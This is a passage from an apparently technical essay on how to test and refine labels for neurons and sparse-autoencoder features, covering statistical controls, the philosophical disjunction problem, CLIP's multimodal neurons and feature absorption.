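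Enkhbayar used an SAE on Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each marked positive or negative. He kept the 512 features with the highest average activation out of 32,768, and the method selected 129 of them with $q = 0.1$. The formula implies that no more than 11 features had equally large negative scores.

The result is promising but preliminary, because it comes from one small model and one random seed, and the only accuracy reported, 77.4 percent, is on the training data. The method for generating the fakes assumes that activations follow bell curves, but SAE features are zero most of the time, so the guarantee may not hold exactly. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75 percent of features carry no relevant signal, which doesn't follow, because a test can miss real links, especially when several features carry the same information.

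None of these corrections protects against a confound. In the study of "reasoning" features, with 1,000 passages of each kind and 16,384 features, chance alone would have produced a largest Cohen's $d$ of roughly 0.18. The selected features averaged between 0.68 and 1.04, so they would have survived any correction. They did respond differently to the two kinds of passage, but many did so because of phrases such as "First, I need to".

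Testing on fresh data has a similar limitation, because a random direction can have a small but real correlation with sentiment that persists in new reviews. The SAE with a random encoder contained a feature that could classify texts with 64 percent accuracy, compared with 72 percent for the best feature of the trained SAE. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, a researcher will find a fairly good one. The control is to search an equal number of random directions and measure how well the best one performs.

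### A test that some label can pass

All these controls test whether something passes when it should fail. The reasoning study lacked a positive control, which uses a case that should pass to make sure that the test can be passed.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built positive controls for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Three attributes describe every prompt: the name that appears twice, the name that appears once, and their order. Because they knew these attributes, the researchers could compute a direction for each value and combine the directions into a supervised dictionary, which serves the same purpose as an SAE but has directions with known meanings. They then ran the same three tests on both kinds of dictionary.

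The first test checks whether the model can still do the task when its activations are replaced with the dictionary's reconstruction, and whether it fails when only the reconstructed part is removed. The second edits one attribute, such as a name, by changing a few features. The researchers counted the features and measured the size of each edit, because replacing all the activations can also change an answer. The third checks whether features fire on the attribute values that their labels name.

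The supervised dictionary did well on all three tests, so the tests can be passed. The SAEs also had interpretable features, but were worse at controlling the model, partly because an SAE often split a two-valued attribute into many features with no clear meaning. SAEs trained on the task's own prompts needed fewer changes per edit than SAEs trained on general text. But the supervised dictionary favours the attributes that people chose, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a useful SAE might divide the task differently.

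Data with known features can serve the same purpose for the training method. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them, which shows that they were recoverable, but another popular type of SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200. When some directions were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, the TopK SAE recovered 43 percent and the other three types between 7 and 9 percent.

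The final-layer units of an image classifier are convenient positive controls for testing labels because their functions are known. A useful check is to give the goldfish unit both its correct label and one that is deliberately too broad. A good procedure should accept "goldfish" and reject "fish".

### Minimum sets

A claim that a unit *fires mostly on X* is about precision. It needs these controls:

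- Draw a fresh random sample of everything on which the unit fires, above a stated threshold, and mix in inputs on which it doesn't. The judge shouldn't know which are which.
- Score the parent concept, two or three siblings and another unit's label on the same inputs.
- Test near misses, and report them separately.
- If the unit came from a search, say how many units the search covered, and test on data that played no part in it.
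- Put at least one unit of known function through the same procedure.

An untrained network isn't necessary here, because the claim isn't about where the pattern came from. Ablation isn't necessary either, because the claim isn't about the output.

A claim that a unit *represents X and the model uses it* needs all of that and more:

- Measure sensitivity, including on unusual ways of expressing X. If several units share the concept, the claim should be about the group.
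- Run the same search on an untrained network and on an equal number of random directions, and compare the best match from each.
- For an SAE feature, look for a counterpart in a second SAE.
- Intervene on inputs with X and on near misses, and predict the change in the output beforehand. Do the same with random units that fire about as often and as strongly, and check a task that shouldn't be affected.
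- Include an intervention that ought to work, such as one on a supervised direction for X, so that a null result means something.

A unit can pass everything on the first list and fail the second. Its label is then still good enough for finding text about X, but an auditor shouldn't use it to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

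## When a unit fires on a near miss, is the label wrong or the unit mistaken?

Suppose a unit labelled "dog" fires on a photograph of a wolf. A tester would record a false positive, but that doesn't explain why the unit fired. The unit might detect dogs and have fired in error. It might detect both dogs and wolves, in which case the label is too narrow. Or it might detect something the two animals share, such as a long muzzle under pointed ears.

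More images can test whether the unit detects muzzles rather than dogs. If it doesn't fire on pugs but does fire on a drawing of a muzzle, the muzzle shape is the better label. But images can't distinguish a dog detector that fires on wolves by mistake from a dog-or-wolf detector that fires on them correctly, because both fire on exactly the same inputs. They differ only in whether firing on a wolf is an error, and a record of activations doesn't include that. If we always widened the label to cover whatever the unit fired on, the unit could never make a mistake.

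### The disjunction problem

Philosophers faced the same difficulty in explaining how thoughts can be about things. On a causal theory, a brain state means "dog" because dogs cause it. But a distant fox may cause the same state. We would like to say that the person has mistaken the fox for a dog, but the theory equally supports saying that the state means "dog or fox" and is right about the fox. Jerry Fodor gave this "disjunction problem" its best-known form in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reviews the proposed solutions and reports that none is generally accepted.

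One proposal is that a state means only what causes it under normal conditions, such as good light and a short distance. Fodor objected that the state might then mean "dog" in good light and "dog or fox" in poor light. He proposed instead that the state means "dog" if foxes cause it only because dogs do, and not the other way round. This test fails when two things are indistinguishable. Before chemists could tell jadeite from nephrite, anything that stopped one from causing the thought "jade" would have stopped the other too. The test fails in the same way for a unit that responds to a shape common to dogs and wolves.

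Another answer is that a state means whatever it was selected to detect. Some rabbits might have neurons that fire and make them freeze when they see a dog. If those rabbits survive more often, the neurons have the function of detecting dogs, and firing at a fox is an error. Critics reply that freezing at anything that looks like a dog would protect a rabbit equally well, so selection doesn't settle whether the neurons detect dogs or things that look like dogs. The same problem arises with real neurons. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes neurons whose activity could represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot.

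This question is easier to answer for neural networks because researchers can inspect the training data. If the data included wolves labelled "wolf", and the unit's firing made the answer "dog" more likely, training worked against that firing, which is a good reason to call it an error. If the data contained no wolves, detecting dogs and detecting dog-like shapes would have been equally useful, so researchers can't use the training history to choose between the two labels. SAE features are harder to judge because the model's training didn't select them. The SAE's own training rewarded it for rebuilding activations with few active features, whether or not any feature matched a concept.

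On a third answer, what a state represents depends on what happens after it occurs. Monkeys respond to a leopard alarm by climbing trees, to an eagle alarm by looking up, and to a snake alarm by looking down. In *Teleosemantics*, the philosopher David Papineau explains that each call represents the situation in which the listeners' response would help them survive. In a network, the later layers play the listeners' role. If a unit's firing makes them favour "dog" over every other animal, firing on a wolf is an error. If it makes them favour both "dog" and "wolf", and other units distinguish the two, the label should include wolves.

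Finally, one could choose the simplest label that fits. "Dog" is simpler than "dog or wolf", but "canid" is also a single word, and it covers foxes too. Simplicity therefore depends partly on which words a language has. This criterion can help in choosing between labels, but it doesn't show that the unit made a mistake.

### Harding's three requirements

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the philosophical discussion into experiments. She proposes that a network's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the network uses that information for a task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

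To test for information, researchers train a probe to predict the property from the activations and check it on new inputs. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activations, the information they share is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains once the activations are known. The probe's average loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, apart from sampling error. If half the photographs show dogs, the uncertainty is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits proves that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits. A probe for "canid" might pass as well, so this test won't settle what to do about the wolf.

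To test whether a model uses a property, an ablation should make probes less certain about that property while barely changing what they predict about others. If the model uses the property, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the label. In an example Harding credits to a referee, a model given the words "the man with the children" assigns a probability of 99 percent to "is" and 1 percent to "are". If removing the information about singular and plural changes these to 50 percent each, the model was using it. If the model instead assigns 99 percent to "was", the output has changed, but the verb is still singular, so the result doesn't support the label.

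To test for misrepresentation, researchers start with inputs the model gets wrong. They change the activations so that probes decode the true value of the property, again leaving other properties alone, and check whether the output improves. Harding gives the example of a version of BERT that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, pushing the activations towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

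The same reasoning suggests an experiment for the dog unit. On wolf photographs that make it fire, one could set the unit to the value it usually takes on photographs without dogs, then compare the model's scores for "dog" and "wolf" with its score for an unrelated animal, such as a cat.

| Result of silencing the unit | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "Dog" falls, "wolf" stays the same or rises | The unit stands for dogs and was wrong about the wolf |
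| "Dog" and "wolf" both fall | The label should include wolves |
| Neither changes | The model doesn't rely on the unit here, or other units compensate |

The comparison with the cat is needed because silencing a unit can make "wolf" more likely relative to "dog" even when the unit was evidence for both. This happens, for example, if the unit adds 3 to the score for "dog" and 2 to the score for "wolf".

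The experiment can't rule out a muzzle detector that raises the score for "dog", which would also give the first result. In that case the unit would have detected the muzzle correctly, and the error would be in the later layers, which use a muzzle as evidence of a dog. Researchers would still need pictures of muzzles without dogs to find out which part of the network caused the error.

Philosophers disagree about whether a test for representation must include misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that it need not, because representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. It also objects that Harding's account makes representation relative to a task, which it argues a general theory should avoid. *Use and usability* (2026) describes another way to define an error, based on the format that the rest of the system can use. If later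 layers can read only linear patterns, for example, the inputs on which even the best linear reader fails could count as misrepresented. For someone testing labels, relativity to a task matters little, since ablation results depend on the task anyway. The requirement that errors be possible is useful whatever its philosophical status, because nobody can test a label that counts every firing as correct.

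### A spider, Spider-Man and the word "spider"

CLIP, which several labelling methods use to compare images with text, contains units that are hard to label for these reasons. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a unit that responds to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of him and to images of the written word "spider". By contrast, an older vision model's detector for people's faces did not respond significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

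If a unit labeled "spider" fires on the written word, that probably isn't a false positive, given how CLIP was trained. The model learned to match images from the internet with their captions, and a picture containing the word "spider" is likely to have a caption about spiders, so firing on the word would have helped with the matching.

Whether the label is wrong or the unit is mistaken can depend on whether CLIP is being used to name the object in a photograph. OpenAI researchers describe a finance neuron in CLIP that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". They got the model to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making this neuron fire. In another test, they wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, and the model assigned a probability of 95.5 percent to "iPod" and 0.2 percent to "meerkat".

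The finance neuron's response to dollar signs was correct if its label is "finance", since dollar signs are about money, but a mistake if its label is "piggy bank". The neuron's activation and history are the same in both cases. Only the task differs, so a label for this neuron should specify the task it is meant to explain.

Goh and colleagues think of these neurons as detecting topics, much as a language model might group related words. They avoid the term "concept neurons" because it could lead people to read too much into the neurons. A topic label is also simpler than a list. "Things to do with spiders" covers the animal, the superhero and the word, and unlike a list of those three items, it predicts that the neuron will respond to other spider-themed images.

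Topics have no exact boundaries. Researchers sorted about 650 images by hand to study a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. More than 90 percent of the images that raised its activation above 30 standard deviations were related to him. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. With a low threshold, a picture of Pence would count as a false positive for "Donald Trump". But if the label means that the neuron responds more strongly to images more closely related to Trump, we should expect a weaker response to a close associate.

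The researchers also judged 50 neurons from the same layer. They found 76 percent interpretable, and another 18 percent polysemantic but with parts that made sense. These figures depend on what people count as one topic. Partly because of human culture, a spider and a man in a spider costume seem to belong together, while cat faces and the fronts of cars don't.

### When the label is too vague to fail

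Some apparent errors come from the wording of the label. Huang and colleagues give several examples from GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL, including "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". This label might cover question marks, or "specifically" might exclude them. Suppose a neuron fires on every full stop and never on a question mark. In a test with 50 of each, its sensitivity is 1 if the label means only full stops, and 0.5 if it means all sentence endings. Two careful testers could report these different figures for the same neuron without either making a mistake.

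Another label is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean Italian food, pizza ingredients or both. More than 30 percent of the labels contain the phrase "related to". Such a phrase lets a tester protect a label from refutation by including any food that makes the neuron fire and excluding any food that doesn't. Testers can prevent this by deciding whether the label covers mozzarella and lasagne before looking at the activations for those foods.

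Even a precise label produces errors if the unit is polysemantic. If a neuron fires on both HTTP requests and Korean text, the two have nothing in common that a broader label could name, so describing both groups is more informative than calling one of them a mistake.

The opposite problem occurs when one concept has several units. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for SAE features that detect the first letter of a word in the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE they found two features for the letter L, one for words starting with a capital and one for words starting in lowercase. Under the label "starts with L", each feature misses the other's words. This is called feature splitting, and it is fairly harmless because both features are easy to find. A probe using both features had an F1 score about 0.08 higher than a probe using only one, and each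 further feature added less than 0.01. The label "starts with L" therefore fits the pair, while each feature needs a narrower label that specifies capital or lowercase.

### The feature that skips "short"

Chanin and colleagues also found a stranger failure in feature 6510 of a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 features. The feature fires on most words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short". Nothing about the spelling explains this, and the model itself can easily name the word's first letter.

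What fires instead is feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short". To find out whether it also carries the first letter, the researchers compared its direction with that of a linear probe for "starts with S". The cosine similarity was only 0.12, about a fifth of the figure for feature 6510. However, feature 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510. Multiplying the two gives

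$$5 \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 1$$

so it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as the usual feature would have.

The researchers then tested whether the model relied on this. They gave it a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of "short". Setting feature 1085 to zero weakened the right answer far more than removing any other feature did. After they took the "starts with S" component out of the feature's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. The specific feature had taken over representing the first letter from the general one, which they call absorption.

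An SAE has a reason to do this, because its training penalises activity. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", at right angles to each other and each of length 1. The activations for "short" are then $f_1 + f_2$. The SAE can rebuild them with any value of $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

$$f_1 + f_2 = (1-\delta)\, f_1 + 1 \cdot (f_2 + \delta f_1)$$

The general feature has an activation of $1-\delta$ and the specific one has an activation of 1, for a total of $2-\delta$. With no absorption ($\delta = 0$), the total is 2. With full absorption ($\delta = 1$), the general feature does not fire and the total is 1, but the reconstruction is still perfect. Many SAEs require every direction to have length 1, which changes the second total to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so absorption still lowers the total.

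Absorption works here because every "short" starts with S. In artificial data with four known directions, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the researchers changed the data so that one direction occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared. It was sometimes partial, as in a version where the strength of the general direction varied and the general feature's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.22 when the specific direction was present. A tester with a high threshold would have recorded the weaker activation as a false negative.

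Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in SAEs with more features or fewer active at once. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the general feature does not fire at all and a single other feature clearly dominates. It also covers layers only up to 17, because by about layer 18 the model has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt, and ablating features on the original word then has little effect.

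The label "starts with S" is wrong about when feature 6510 fires, because the feature doesn't fire on "short". It still correctly describes the feature's *direction*, because adding that direction adds the information that a word starts with S. The model hasn't made an error, since its activations contain this information for "short" and it gives the correct answer. The feature misses "short" because of how the SAE divided those activations.

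First letters are an unusually easy case because a program can check every word. Nobody has a comparable check for deception. A "deception" feature could fire on most lies but skip one kind that has its own feature, and its top-activating examples would not show this. Absorption can also make low-activation contrasts misleading. A search for words similar to "shore" on which feature 6510 does not fire might return "short", and a labelling model could then wrongly label the feature as unrelated to the letter S. The strict definition of a reasoning feature requires it to fire however the reasoning is worded, so absorption alone could disqualify a feature that tracks reasoning in most text.

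### Narrow it, join it or drop it

Once a label has failed for reasons other than a faulty test, researchers can do three things with it.

Narrowing the label suits a unit that misses a recognisable part of the concept, such as the L feature that fires only on capitals. For feature 6510, the narrower label would be "starts with S, except for words whose own features have absorbed the letter". This label is clumsy, but it predicts that if the feature skips another word starting with S, a more specific feature should be active there and carry the letter.

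One option is to add the near miss to the label, making it a disjunction. "Korean text or HTTP requests" is an accurate label for a unit that responds to both. "Dog or wolf" is less convincing, at least until someone has tested foxes and coyotes, because a single broader concept may fit better.

There is little reason to keep a label if its errors have no pattern and it predicts new activations no better than a random unit's label would. The unit may respond to something for which people have no word, or it may be a poor unit to study. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a description fails, researchers can improve either the description or the way they divided the network into parts. Absorption is a good reason to consider dividing the network differently, since a linear probe found first letters better than any single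 SAE feature did.

Repairing a label after every failure is risky. "Dog" becomes "dog or wolf", then "dog or wolf, but not pugs", then "dog or wolf, but not pugs, or a brown cushion". Each repair removes an error, and eventually the label fits perfectly because it lists the test results.

One way to judge a repair is to charge for its length. Suppose a tester has tried 1,000 photographs, and each word in a label costs 15 bits, enough to pick it from a vocabulary of about 33,000. The tester also has to list the $k$ photographs the label gets wrong, which takes about

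$$\log_2 \binom{1000}{k}$$

bits. If the unit fired on one wolf, listing that exception costs 10 bits, while adding "or wolf" to the label costs 30, so the exception should stay an exception. If it fired on eight wolves, listing them costs about 64 bits, and the longer label is worth it. A label that simply listed every photograph on which the unit fired, say 50 of the 1,000, would need about 280 bits and would predict nothing about the next photograph.

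The exact penalties are arbitrary, and a language with a short word for "dog or wolf" would give a different answer. A more robust principle is that a repair is worth keeping if it covers several failures or rests on an independently found cause, as with feature 1085. Either way, the repair must be tested on new inputs, because it was based on the old ones.

### Is English the right language for labels?

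Huang and colleagues think the trouble may lie with natural language itself. English is vague, ambiguous and dependent on context. People can ask each other what they meant, but the labelling methods available in 2023 offered no way to do that. Researchers could define a stricter kind of English and train models to write it, but readers would then need training to understand it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better in that case.

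This is clearly right for some labels, such as "starts with S", which takes one line of code. Writing the label as code also requires the author to decide whether a question mark counts. Some computations can hardly be described in ordinary English. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock-like scale using a Fourier transform, a method researchers understood only in retrospect.

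Nobody knows how to write a short program that detects sarcasm. A program could call another language model to make the judgement, but the instructions to that model would still be in English. People can read English without special training, and Huang and colleagues accept that its vagueness is part of what makes it so expressive. English can also describe unfamiliar concepts once someone has discovered them. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, and "fingers around a fish" is an odd but clear label for that concept.

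A tester can now ask a labelling agent what a label means, which weakens the complaint that nobody can. For example, the tester can ask whether "specifically periods" includes question marks, and the agent can measure the unit's activation on some question marks before it answers. The answer is definite, but it also needs testing.

For most units, the practical choice is to keep the English phrase and attach a rule to it. The rule for "dog" might include puppies and drawings of dogs, exclude wolves and the written word "dog", and give the threshold above which the unit counts as firing. A program should apply the rule if possible. Otherwise, two people who use it to sort the same photographs should mostly agree. If they don't, the label is still too vague, and the tester can find this out before measuring any activations.
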